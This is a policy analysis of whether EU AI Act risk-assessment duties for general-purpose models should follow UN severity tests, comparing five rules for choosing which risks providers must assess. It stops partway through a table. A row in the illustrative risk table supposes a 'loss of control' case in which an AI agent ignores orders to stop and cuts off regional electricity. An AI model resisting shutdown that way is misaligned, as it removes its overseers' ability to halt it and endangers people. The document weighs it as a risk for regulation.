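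Unlike the US state definitions, this scale places the loss of rights beside deaths and money. But it combines scale and scope in a single grade. A journalist who spends ten years in prison because a model revealed her identity has no clear place in the rights column, where every level above the lowest involves thousands of people. Reversibility appears only in the column for environmental damage. The panel's rankings therefore do not follow the three tests of the Guiding Principles.

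If companies and governments carried on as usual, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyber-attacks. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. If organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber-attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

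The top five risks are too close to rank confidently. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. For false information, it was 12.8%, with an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, so even these two intervals overlap.

Saeri and colleagues set no threshold for consensus on severity because the experts gave probability distributions rather than single scores. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. They agreed more about who is exposed, reaching consensus in 81% of cases where their median rating of a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for prevention, although who should have a legal duty for downstream harm is a separate question.

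There are several reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who have no record of accurate forecasting and may be more worried than other experts. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and they rated only subjects they knew. The researchers also acknowledge that equal grades may not mean equal harm, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths rather than one million.

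The wording of the question also affected the ranking. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of the 24 risks when everyone chose the three that concerned them most, but twentieth by average severity.

A provider could not copy this ranking into the assessment of a particular model, because competition between developers is not a property of any model and "false information" covers both a slightly wrong date and a recommendation to take a fatal dose. The Delphi method would be more useful for a narrower question, such as how grave it would be for a model to identify an anonymous critic. The panel could include people who have lived under surveillance, which would also provide some of the consultation the Guiding Principles call for.

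### What a provider could state before release

The evidence supports different statements for each test, and the confidence ratings in this table are judgements drawn from the studies above.

| Test | What the provider could state | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The gravest harm that could credibly follow from the model's outputs, with a rough grade and reasons | High for deaths and other extreme harms, lower for mild or intangible ones |
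| Scope | Differences in results between groups, and a range for the number of people affected under stated assumptions about use | Fairly high for the groups and tasks tested, low for the number of people |
| Irremediability | Which harms nobody could undo, and what the provider itself could stop, trace or correct | High for deaths and the provider's own controls, low for most other victims' chances of recovery |
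| Likelihood | An upper limit on the failure rate, per use and per year | Moderate for uses tested with real people, low for new uses and deliberate misuse |

Suppose a provider expects people to ask its new model about their medicines. Before release, it could state that a wrong dose could kill and that testers found no potentially fatal errors in 3,000 conversations, so the rate in similar conversations is probably below one in 1,000. If it expected one million to ten million such conversations a year, it could estimate an upper limit of 1,000 to 10,000 dangerous answers a year. It could not predict the number of deaths, because some users would check with a pharmacist and others would misread a correct answer.

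A provider can assess scale with the least knowledge of future products. For example, advice to take a fatal dose is equally grave in any app. To estimate scope and likelihood, the provider needs assumptions about use, which it can publish and replace with real figures after release. If it does not know what help victims would have, it should record irremediability as "unknown", because readers could mistake a middling score for a finding when it is only a guess.

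## The argument for a duty based on severity, premise by premise

A provider can often name the gravest harm its model might do before anyone uses the model. A severity test is therefore workable, at least in part, but that doesn't show that the law should make companies apply one. The case for such a duty rests on five premises:

1. A duty to assess a risk should follow the gravity of the harm it could do to people.
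2. Scale, scope and irremediability identify grave harm well enough to bind companies.
3. The AI Act permits regulators to use these tests.
4. Model providers can detect and reduce the harms concerned.
5. Other laws leave a gap.

No published source appears to argue for all five premises. UN officials support something close to the premise about gravity. Digital rights groups have argued that the Act covers risks to rights, that providers can act on those risks, and that other laws do not do enough. But nobody seems to have proposed using the three UN tests to decide which model risks a provider must assess.

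Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, come closest. They propose four criteria for calling a risk systemic: the scale and scope of the damage, harm to groups that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and the way failures spread through connected systems. Some of these resemble the UN tests, but they come from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. In one of their examples, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. They count this as a serious harm to him but perhaps not a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional, whereas under the UN tests the harm to him alone could be enough.

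### Should the duty follow gravity?

On 18 June 2026, the UN human rights office published a report on human rights due diligence for AI. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists the report's recommendations, which include impact assessments throughout an AI system's life. The office also recommends that states prohibit or refrain from using a system for policing, border control, welfare or military use if nobody can effectively reduce its risks.

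These recommendations address states. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the office treats due diligence as a duty states already have under international law. He traces it to cases such as the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in the United States. The duty arises once a state knows, or ought to know, that harm is foreseeable. Researchers have documented biased algorithms for years, so a government cannot credibly claim that it could not have foreseen harm from them.

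None of this binds AI providers directly, although states could pass the duty on to them. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises the UN human rights office's advice that states regulate private developers through rules, supervision and incentives. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* adds that developers should face due diligence requirements. But García Salamanca points out that the office proposes no binding mechanism to make states comply.

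Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was more direct in a speech to national human rights institutions, encouraging them to advocate "mandatory human rights due diligence" in the design, development and deployment of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*.

Mandatory due diligence is still not a duty that depends on severity. It starts by considering every human right, whereas the UN office reserves its strictest advice for certain uses, such as policing and welfare. A government could follow much of that advice by regulating police software, without requiring model providers to assess anything.

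The moral argument for gravity is simpler than the legal one. A person who dies after a chatbot recommends the wrong dose has lost as much as a person who dies in a nerve agent attack. If the possible loss is the reason for looking ahead, a provider has that reason in both cases. But the gravity of a harm doesn't show how much the provider contributed to it. A terrorist might also use a model to correct the spelling in a threatening letter, and it would be odd to require the provider to assess spelling correction because terrorism is grave. A sensible duty would also need a causal link, such as a credible path from the model's behaviour to the harm.

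Some of the Code's critics would make the opposite objection. In CDT's open letter to the European Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning*, about fifteen organisations and individuals say that systemic risks "do not need further narrowing on severity". They want providers to assess discrimination because it affects rights, whether or not it passes another test. A severity rule could disappoint them if it let a provider dismiss a widespread bias as mild.

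Gravity is therefore a good reason to add a risk to the required assessments. It is a much weaker reason to take one off.

### Would a severity rule misuse the Guiding Principles?

Under the Guiding Principles, a company should consider all its possible harms to people. It uses severity only to decide which of them to deal with first (Principle 24). A law that required providers to assess only severe risks would apply the severity test without the duty it was meant to serve, which is to consider every possible harm.

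This objection also has a practical side, because providers learn how severe a risk is partly by assessing it. Suppose a provider notices that its model often confuses people who share a surname. The fault looks trivial, so the provider never studies it. A police force then uses the model to summarise criminal records, and officers arrest the wrong man. Nobody could have known whether the risk was minor without first asking where the fault might matter.

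Defenders of a severity rule can fairly reply that if a company's value chain is too large to examine in full, the Guiding Principles let it concentrate on the areas where the risk to people is most significant. The developer of a model that thousands of other companies build on is in that position. The EU's due diligence directive already makes this idea a legal duty. So severity can sometimes guide what a company studies, as well as what it fixes.

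But the permission applies only when a full examination is impractical and the company has already looked broadly enough to know which areas to select. The objection therefore defeats a rule that exempts lesser risks from any assessment, but not one that requires a brief look at every risk and a full assessment of the severe ones.

Companies may also treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. OpenAI's public summary of its framework, for instance, covers only the Code's four specified risks. A severity rule might have the same effect, and risks just below its threshold would then get less attention than the Guiding Principles call for. That is a reason to state in the law that companies remain responsible for those risks, but only a weak reason to prefer the present list, which leaves out many graver ones.

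### Can a relative test fix a legal category?

When companies rank harms under Principle 24, severity is relative to the other harms they have found. A legislature could not copy that approach into law unchanged. If a law required every provider to assess only its three most severe risks, a provider that sells its model to police forces in forty countries would not have to assess the risk that officers will use it to find and jail peaceful critics, if that risk ranked fourth. A provider whose model mostly writes product descriptions would have to assess the risk of an offensive slogan, if that risk ranked first.

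The Guiding Principles also use severity without relying on a ranking. Companies should put more effort into due diligence where potential harms are severe, and they should report formally on severe risks. In both cases, a harm is severe because of what it does to people, regardless of the company's other risks. Legislators often set thresholds for things that come in degrees. The GDPR, for example, requires an impact assessment before a company processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people.

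So a legal category is possible, but the three tests do not set its threshold. A legislature would have to choose a threshold and defend it, and could not claim that the UN had already set one.

How precise the line needs to be depends on the consequences of crossing it. A company that could face a fine of 3% of its global turnover should be able to tell in advance which risks it has to assess. The tests meet that standard for death, torture, long imprisonment or the loss of a home, but not for a modest loss of privacy that affects millions, where careful assessors could disagree. But the existing law has the same problem, since two providers with identical evidence of hiring bias can already reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities.

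The tests can also miss cumulative harms, which build up from many small ones. In its 2026 report, the UN office asks states to look for such harms. Suppose a model slightly undervalues people who write in a certain dialect. One of them loses a few marks on a job application, pays a little more for a loan and drops two places on a landlord's list. An assessor who graded each risk separately might find none severe, although together they could keep the person poor for years.

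The premise about the tests is sound for the gravest harms to individuals, once a legislature has set the severity threshold. For widespread mild harms and cumulative harms, the tests need worked examples or more rules before they can fairly bind anyone.

### The 2025 dispute over the Code

Whether the AI Act permits a severity test depends partly on whether the Act covers risks to rights. That second question became a public dispute in March 2025, when the Code's drafters removed discrimination from the list of risks that must be assessed.

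The open letter answered three defences of the change. The first was that the Code would be easier to follow if it matched companies' existing safety frameworks. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The second was that harm to rights arises mainly in finished products. They replied that a duty on product makers does not cancel the duty on the model's provider. The third was that a systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities. The signatories cited another letter in reply, in which politicians who had negotiated the Act described systemic risks as significant because of their reach or their effects.

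Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer, took the same side. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) argue that systemic risks can result simply from a model's large-scale adoption. They trace recital 110, the Act's explanation of systemic risk, to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. That code expressly mentions bias, discrimination and privacy, so those words are unlikely to be in the recital by accident.

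CDT also argues from consistency. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own rules if technical standards for AI do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, so it would be strange to accept the same omission in the Code.

Judges start from the words the legislature adopted, even though negotiators know what they hoped to achieve. Those words include "specific to the high-impact capabilities", and a letter written afterwards does not change them. The critics make a strong case that risks to rights can be systemic, but they do not show that every serious risk to rights is systemic.

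Companies disliked the March draft for different reasons. Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft* that the technology lobby group CCIA found the draft's external risk assessments burdensome. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed removing even harmful manipulation from the list of risks that must be assessed.

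The final Code satisfied neither camp, though some observers thought it had ended the division between required and optional risks. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcome that the Code "does not distinguish between systemic risks". That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that every signatory must still assess four specified risks. Torchio and Goodger also want the next review, due by 2027, to add discrimination to the Code's appendix. The appendix already lists non-discrimination as an example, so the change would matter only if discrimination became a required risk.

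### Three readings of "specific"

In their statement on the European Commission's final text, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the duties enforced only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their aim is clear, but it is less clear how to test whether a particular risk qualifies.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings. The *category* reading requires the type of risk to be unique to the most advanced models. The *level* reading allows weaker models to pose the same type of risk, but the combination of probability and severity must be significantly higher in the most advanced ones. The *capability* reading requires only that the risk come from an ability the most advanced models have, such as producing text, even if weaker models have it too. The table applies each reading to three familiar risks.

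| Reading | Help with a biological weapon | Hiring bias | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Excluded, because older models can give some help | Excluded | Excluded |
| Level | Covered if advanced models help much more | Arguable | Probably excluded, unless new models make the images much easier to produce or more convincing |
| Capability | Covered | Covered | Covered |

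The category reading would exclude too much, including biological weapons, which the Code requires every signatory to assess. The Code's descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks refer to attacks that a model makes easier or more destructive, so they fit the level reading.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the capability reading as policy but conclude that the level reading better describes current law. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as more than the ordinary ability to generate text or images.

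If that is right, the chairs and their critics disagree less than their language suggests. Both could accept that a marked increase in risk is enough. They still disagree about how to measure the increase, particularly whether wider use counts.

Suppose an old model wrongly rejects 2% of qualified job applicants, and employers use it to screen 10,000 of them. Its successor wrongly rejects only 1%, but employers trust it so much more that they use it to screen five million. The new model is safer per application, but the number of people wrongly rejected rises from 200 to 50,000, so it does 250 times as much harm across society.

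The total is the better measure for a law about systemic risk, because the definition refers to reach. CDT likewise argues that the most advanced models amplify existing risks through their unprecedented scale. But the provider could still ask why employers chose the new model. The increase has a plausible link to the model's capabilities if employers chose it because it was more capable, but a much weaker one if it was merely cheaper. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors treat adoption as sufficient by itself, so they do not need this distinction, but the wording of the Act probably requires it.

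Hacker and colleagues accept the link for discrimination. They find the evidence on model size and bias mixed, but argue that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the remaining bias does greater damage. They also find an effect on the EU market, because biased hiring tools keep workers out of jobs that suit them and biased credit scores restrict access to capital. They are less sure about false statements by chatbots. Newer models make fewer of them, but the remaining ones may be more convincing.

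The level reading gives severity a place in the law, because the Act defines risk partly by severity. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret its appendix in light of severity when they are in doubt. But a risk counts as specific only if the most advanced models increase it. If they are about as likely as older models to give a patient fatal advice, the risk fails this condition, however many patients might die.

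The Act therefore permits regulators to use the severity tests as an aid, for instance to judge whether an impact is significant or to interpret an unclear case, but not as a substitute for specificity. A duty based on severity alone would need new legislation, and this premise is the weakest of the five under present law.

Hacker and colleagues suggest that legislators could change that by defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, then deciding separately which companies have to assess it. Legislators could still use a computing threshold to exempt small firms, without assuming that those firms' models are incapable of serious harm.

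Until then, the ambiguity favours whoever applies the definition first, normally the provider. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper in which Theodoros Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit this ambiguity. For example, a company might accept that a risk was significant but deny that it was systemic.

### What providers can detect and reduce

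Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying every vehicle that contains it. Studying a common fault at its source is efficient for the same reason. But an engine does much the same job in every car, while a model may rank job applicants in one product and write bedtime stories in another. A provider can therefore study the model without learning how either product will affect people.

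Providers have their clearest advantage with training data. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large collection of images for training AI. Outside researchers could find child sexual abuse material in it because the collection was open. Most training data is closed, so the provider is often the only one who can search it and remove such material. The same applies to medical records or home addresses that a model might memorise.

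Companies that build on a model may have too little information to do this work themselves. CDT objected that the March 2025 draft required providers to document how they detected bias in their data, but not to share those methods with downstream companies. A recruitment firm could measure the scores its tool gave to different groups and still not know what caused a gap between them.

Others doubt that providers can assess these risks properly. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its response to the first draft, Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, questioned how large-scale discrimination relates to anything measurable in a model outside a particular deployment. Under the industry submission, the required list would contain only risks that providers can assess in the model itself.

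It is reasonable to doubt how large the harm would be, but less reasonable to doubt that it exists. If a model gives very different marks to CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, the model has a fault, and the provider can find it before it has any customers.

Reducing the harm may be harder than finding it. In the research on African American English that CDT cites, better understanding did not remove the prejudice, which is troubling. Hacker and colleagues similarly report that some training methods reduce explicit bias, while implicit bias appears to have increased with model size in the Llama and OpenAI GPT families. These findings come from earlier generations of models and do not establish a general law, but they suggest that a provider could teach its model to stop repeating stereotypes, pass a simple test for them, and still sell a model that rates certain speakers lower.

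A provider in that position could still help by warning recruitment companies about the gap, forbidding fully automatic rejections in its terms of use, or delaying the release. A provider can have a duty to assess even if it cannot fix every fault it finds.

This premise holds for harm that begins in the training data or in a tendency the model shows across many products, but not for harm that comes mainly from one customer's procedures, such as a benefits office's two-year wait for appeal hearings. Cases like medical advice fall in between, because the provider can test the model's answers but needs real users, or at least recruited ones, to find out what people do with them.

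### What other laws cover

CDT quotes the drafters' view that risks such as discrimination were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The drafters named the Act's rules for AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest digital companies, known as gatekeepers. CDT responded to each of these in turn.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Gap according to CDT |
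|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk rules | Makers of certain AI systems, and some organisations that use them | Risk management, checks for biased data, and some fundamental rights impact assessments | Products outside the high-risk list, and model providers that do not also make the system |
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | Minimal use of data, and data protection impact assessments | Uncertainty about how the duties apply to a trained model |
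| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Regular assessment of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights | Model providers that do not run such a service |
| Digital Markets Act | Designated gatekeepers | Conduct rules for their core platform services | No assessment of fundamental rights at all |

The high-risk rules matter most for hiring. They require the maker of a recruitment tool to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or technical information. CDT concludes that the rules would not cover bias in the underlying model, because redesigning the tool would not change the model. This is slightly overstated, since the maker could remove names from a CV before sending it to the model, keep a human in charge of rejections, or switch to another provider. Removing a dialect from a recorded interview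 would be harder.

The high-risk rules have also been delayed since CDT wrote its reply, and will not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027. Employment law already prohibits discrimination, but a rejected applicant who wants to sue has to find out that software was involved. A right to sue after a harm also does little to make anyone look for the bias beforehand.

Privacy is better covered, because the GDPR can bind a model provider directly and already requires assessments of risky processing. CDT mainly complains that the rules are uncertain. In a 2024 opinion, Europe's data protection authorities said they would decide case by case whether a model was anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. They offered only a non-binding set of measures that might help. CDT wanted the Code to settle which measures providers should take. This uncertainty is a good reason for clearer guidance,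 but a weaker reason to require a second assessment of the same risk.

The Digital Services Act covers some AI models only because of who owns them. Hacker and colleagues discuss Grok, a chatbot that produced large numbers of sexual images without consent on the social network X. X has to assess its risks because it is a very large platform. If a small photo-editing app had used the same model, the Act would not have required the app or the model's provider to assess those risks. The new EU ban on such images narrows this gap, but only for finished systems.

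Where a very large platform does contain a model, recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the company has met its AI Act duties if it has managed the risk under the Digital Services Act, unless significant new systemic risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the company studies how the platform and the model make each other's risks worse. For example, a recommender system can show millions of people a biased answer that would have reached one person in a private chat.

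The drafters' reference to the Digital Markets Act is the hardest to defend, because that law deals mainly with market power. A company could follow every rule in it without asking whether its model discriminates.

CDT was answering the drafters, so it did not examine every other law that might apply. But the gap exists for many harms from general-purpose chatbots. Hacker and colleagues note that typical chatbot uses often fall outside the high-risk categories, so no specific duty covers false and dangerous answers. The gap is wide for medical advice from an ordinary chatbot, temporarily wide for hiring bias, and fairly narrow for personal data. The premise is therefore true of only some risks, and a legislator would have to check each one.

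### The cost of assessing more risks

Even if all five premises are true, the duty could still be a mistake, because the extra work could draw attention away from more serious risks. The industry submission warns that unnecessary requirements would use up "finite risk management resources" and says that few outside experts can assess systemic risks at the model level. Torchio and Goodger, who support broader coverage of rights, accept that too wide a definition of systemic risk could burden developers and hold back even low-risk models.

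A short list can also misdirect attention. Hugging Face argued in December 2024 that the first draft concentrated on remote dangers and would leave more likely harms short of resources. Its description of loss of control as speculative is now out of date, but its general point still holds, because any list directs money towards the risks on it. The relevant comparison is between the harm a provider would miss by studying hiring bias and the harm it would miss by not studying it. Neither side has published figures for this.

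Providers can limit the work involved. Under the European Commission's final text of the Code, the depth of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk, and a provider need not repeat work that is still valid. A provider could run its test with altered CVs on each new model, and commission a longer study only if the gap had grown or employers had begun to use the model in a new way. That would take much less effort than a new study of every right before every release.

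Cost is a stronger objection for some providers than for others. A company that spends billions of euros on computing can afford several more assessments, as long as they do not all have to be done in the last few weeks before a release. The Code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms. But if the Commission left the computing threshold where it is and hundreds of models crossed it, a longer list of required assessments would increasingly apply to companies with far fewer staff than the drafters had in mind.

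## Rules that could separate required from discretionary risks

The extra work a longer list would create depends on the rule for selecting risks. EU law already has one way to select by severity, although legislators wrote it for finished products rather than models. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the Act's high-risk list, which includes software for sorting CVs.

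### The precedent in Article 7

*Article 7* of the AI Act lists eleven criteria that the Commission must take into account, and two of them are similar to the severity tests. One concerns the harm's "intensity" and "its ability to affect multiple persons", which are close to scale and scope. The other concerns whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", which is close to irremediability.

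The remaining criteria include how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can opt out of its decisions, and whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using it. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether EU law already offers effective redress. Claims for damages do not count as redress here, so a right to compensation cannot lower a use's assessed risk.

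Under Article 7, the Commission can add a new use to the list only if its risk is at least equal to the risk from uses already there. The article gives no weights or formula for making this comparison. The test partly solves the problem that severity is relative, because the list supplies a fixed standard of comparison. A rule for models could work the same way and require assessment of any risk at least as severe as a listed one, such as harmful manipulation. But someone would have to decide whether making a fake sexual image of a person is as bad as misleading a voter, and the mildest risk on the list would set the threshold for adding any other risk.

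The new use must also fall within one of eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, regardless of how severe its harms are. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), one EU country asked whether therapy chatbots that are not medical devices should count as high-risk. The Commission accepted that they could damage people's mental health, but replied that most of them fit none of the uses now on the list, and decided to monitor them. A general companion chatbot does not obviously belong in any of the eight areas either, so the Commission might be unable to add it however many users it harmed. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for considering new areas.

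### Whether the Commission has used the power

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 7 by December 2026. Its first yearly report, in May, proposed no change to the high-risk list. Many EU governments considered a change premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. It is also unclear whether the Commission could have acted. AI Act Documents lists Article 7 as taking effect on 2 December 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, gives the Commission the power for five years from August 2024. If the Commission adds a use, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by three months.

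The report is still useful as a trial of the criteria. The European Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. It selected about 30% for closer study, and about a third of those, or some 380 incidents, probably belonged to one of the eight high-risk areas. Many of these involved uses already on the list. Some of the rest looked milder than the listed uses. Cameras that detect traffic offences are one example, because a speeding fine is less intrusive than a criminal case.

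The database draws mostly on news reports, as the Commission acknowledges, so an applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to appear in it. Yet the Commission relied partly on the absence of known incidents to conclude that most AI systems that personalise lessons for people studying on their own pose less risk than the listed ones. That may be right, but there could also be no known incidents if the harm were common and hard to see.

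The report also found a gap in the Act's separate list of banned practices. The bans on manipulating or exploiting people did not cover systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, because such systems don't manipulate the victim into doing anything. Legislators added a ban, which took effect 18 months after the last incident in the Commission's sample. Politicians can therefore change a list fairly quickly when they agree, but this ban came too late for people whose images were already circulating.

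### Five possible rules

These five rules are constructed for comparison, and the fixed list is the only one a regulator has adopted. Under the other four, a risk counts as required only if there is a credible path from the model to the harm.

- **Fixed list.** A risk is required if the regulator has named it. The list here is the Code's four specified risks.
- **One-test rule.** A risk is required if its scale, scope or irremediability is high.
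- **Two-test rule.** A risk is required if at least two of the three are high.
- **Score rule.** Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The provider adds the three severity scores and multiplies the sum by the score for likelihood. A risk is required if the result is 15 or more, out of a possible 27.
- **Presumption.** Every risk is required unless the provider files a signed statement, with evidence, that no credible path exists or that fewer than two severity tests are high. The regulator can reject the statement, and an unknown rating counts as high.

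The one-test rule is closest to the UN human rights office's guide, under which a harm can be severe even if it meets only one test. The presumption has the same threshold as the two-test rule but puts the burden of proof on the provider.

| Rule | Who decides | Evidence needed | What happens after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The regulator or the drafters of a code | None from the provider | Nothing, until someone amends the list |
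| One-test rule | The provider, subject to correction by the regulator | A reasoned grade for each severity test | The provider grades the risk again |
| Two-test rule | The provider, subject to correction by the regulator | A reasoned grade for each severity test | The provider grades the risk again |
| Score rule | The provider, using a formula and threshold set by the regulator | Grades for severity and an estimate of likelihood | The provider recalculates the score |
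| Presumption | The regulator, if the provider asks for an exemption | Proof that the risk falls below the threshold | Any exemption that the incident contradicts lapses |

Under the Code, a serious incident can already require a new assessment, which would be a suitable time to grade the risk again. In the European Commission's final text, near misses and incidents involving a similar model from another company can also require one. If a competitor's chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, a provider could not wait for a death among its own users before reassessing the risk.

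Incidents would affect the rules differently, however. A death caused by a chatbot mostly shows that such deaths are more likely than people thought, without changing how grave they are. The score would therefore rise, but the one-test and two-test rules do not include likelihood, so their results would change only if the incident revealed a new kind of harm or more victims than expected. Because the score rule responds most to incidents, it may require an assessment only after someone has been hurt.

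The presumption has a precedent in the rules for finished products. A company whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid most of the duties by arguing that the system poses no significant risk. It has to document that assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus on AI shortened the registration form but still requires companies to document the assessment, and national authorities should be able to request it.

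### Eight risks under five rules

Suppose a provider is about to release a model with 200 million expected users. The model can write text, make images and operate software, and the provider runs it on its own servers. The ratings below and the test results behind them are illustrative. The ratings exclude the effect of the provider's filters, because the provider has not yet shown that the filters work.

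High scale means death, lasting damage to health or the loss of most of a right. Medium scale means another serious loss, such as losing a livelihood. Scope is high if the harm could affect more than a million people and medium if it could affect at least a thousand. Irremediability is high if nobody could restore most victims to an equivalent position, and medium if someone could do so only partly or late. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens at least once in the year after release. It is low if under 10%, medium from 10% to 50%, and high above 50%.

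| Risk, and the harm assessed | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass-casualty weapons:** an attacker releases a pathogen with the model's help | High: people die | High: millions live within reach | High: nobody can bring back the dead | Low: the attacker still needs materials and skill |
| **Loss of control:** an AI agent ignores orders to stop and cuts off electricity | High: some hospital patients die | High: a whole region loses power | High: nobody can bring back the dead | Low: testers saw no resistance to shutdown, but may have missed it |
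| **Cyber offence:** criminals shut down a payments company for a week | Medium: people miss wages and rent | High: the company has millions of customers | Medium: payments resume, but some small firms have closed | High: testers saw the model exploit similar flaws |
| **Harmful manipulation:** a campaign misleads voters with personal messages | Medium: voters lose a free choice, but not their safety | High: it reaches millions of voters | High: nobody repeats the election | Medium: campaigns would try, but voters may ignore them |
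| **Sexual images of children, or made without consent** | High: lasting trauma | High: anyone with a photograph online could be a victim | High: copies keep circulating | High: people already misuse similar models this way |
| **Discrimination:** recruitment tools reject people with foreign-sounding names | Medium: applicants lose a livelihood | High: employers screen millions of people | Medium: some applicants find other work, but later | High: the gap in marks appeared in every test |
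| **Leaked personal data:** the model repeats medical records it has memorised | Medium: a serious loss of privacy | Medium: an estimated 50,000 people | High: nobody can make the records secret again | Medium: testers needed unusual prompts |
| **Encouragement of self-harm:** a suicidal user dies after the model encourages him | High: death | High: an estimated two million users mention such thoughts | High: nobody can bring back the dead | Medium: it happened only in long test conversations |

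The low rating for weapons is roughly in line with expert opinion. The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and cyber-attacks causing a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, at 21% over five years. Assuming the same chance every year, that is about 4.6% a year for all the world's models together. Smaller attacks are more likely, though, so a cautious provider might choose a medium rating.

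The next table applies the five rules. The ratings are in the order scale, scope, irremediability and likelihood, with H for high, M for medium and L for low.

| Risk | Ratings | Fixed list | One-test rule | Two-test rule | Score rule | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | H H H L | Required | Required | Required | Discretionary (9) | Required |
| Loss of control | H H H L | Required | Required | Required | Discretionary (9) | Required |
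| Cyber offence | M H M H | Required | Required | Discretionary | Required (21) | Exemption possible |
| Harmful manipulation | M H H M | Required | Required | Required | Required (16) | Required |
| Sexual images | H H H H | Discretionary | Required | Required | Required (27) | Required |
| Discrimination | M H M H | Discretionary | Required | Discretionary | Required (21) | Exemption possible |
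| Leaked personal data | M M H M | Discretionary | Required | Discretionary | Discretionary (14) | Exemption possible |
| Encouragement of self-harm | H H H M | Discretionary | Required | Required | Required (18) | Required |

Harmful manipulation is the only risk that must be assessed under all five rules. This is a little surprising, since it is rarely the first danger people think of and does not have the highest rating for scale.

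Under the score rule, weapons and loss of control have the lowest scores in the table, even though they get the top grade on every severity test. The rule multiplies the severity sum by one when likelihood is low, so no unlikely risk can score more than 9. Lowering the threshold to 9 would make both risks required, but it would also make the other six required, including leaked data, because nothing in the table scores less. A regulator could choose a different formula, but any formula that gives likelihood this much influence would tend to exclude rare disasters, which are the best reason for assessing a model before release.

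The two-test rule has a different weakness because its result can depend on which example of a harm the provider chooses. Cyber offence is discretionary here because the provider described an attack on a payments company. If it had described an attack on hospitals, scale would be high and the assessment would be required. Both attacks are credible, and the same model could help with either. A severity rule therefore has to state which harm the provider should rate. The obvious choice is the gravest credible harm, which suits the one-test and two-test rules. It suits the score rule less well because the gravest version of a harm is usually also the least likely.

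A regulator could combine the rules. If it kept the fixed list and added the two-test rule for everything else, the four specified risks would stay required, and sexual images and self-harm would become required too. Discrimination and leaked data would still be discretionary unless the regulator applied the presumption to the remaining risks, in which case the provider would have to prove its case for leaving them out.

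That would be difficult for leaked data, because the figure of 50,000 people is only an estimate. Under the two-test rule, the provider could rate scope as "medium" and skip the assessment, whereas the presumption would require it to show why the true number could not be over a million. If it could not show this, scope would count as high and the assessment would go ahead.

### When one rating changes

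Another assessor could reasonably disagree with several of these ratings. Changing a single rating by one grade would reverse some of the results, and the number reversed depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Results out of eight that one change could reverse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0 | New ratings have no effect |
| One-test rule | 3 | Discrimination becomes discretionary if scope falls to medium |
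| Two-test rule | 4 | Discrimination becomes required if irremediability rises to high |
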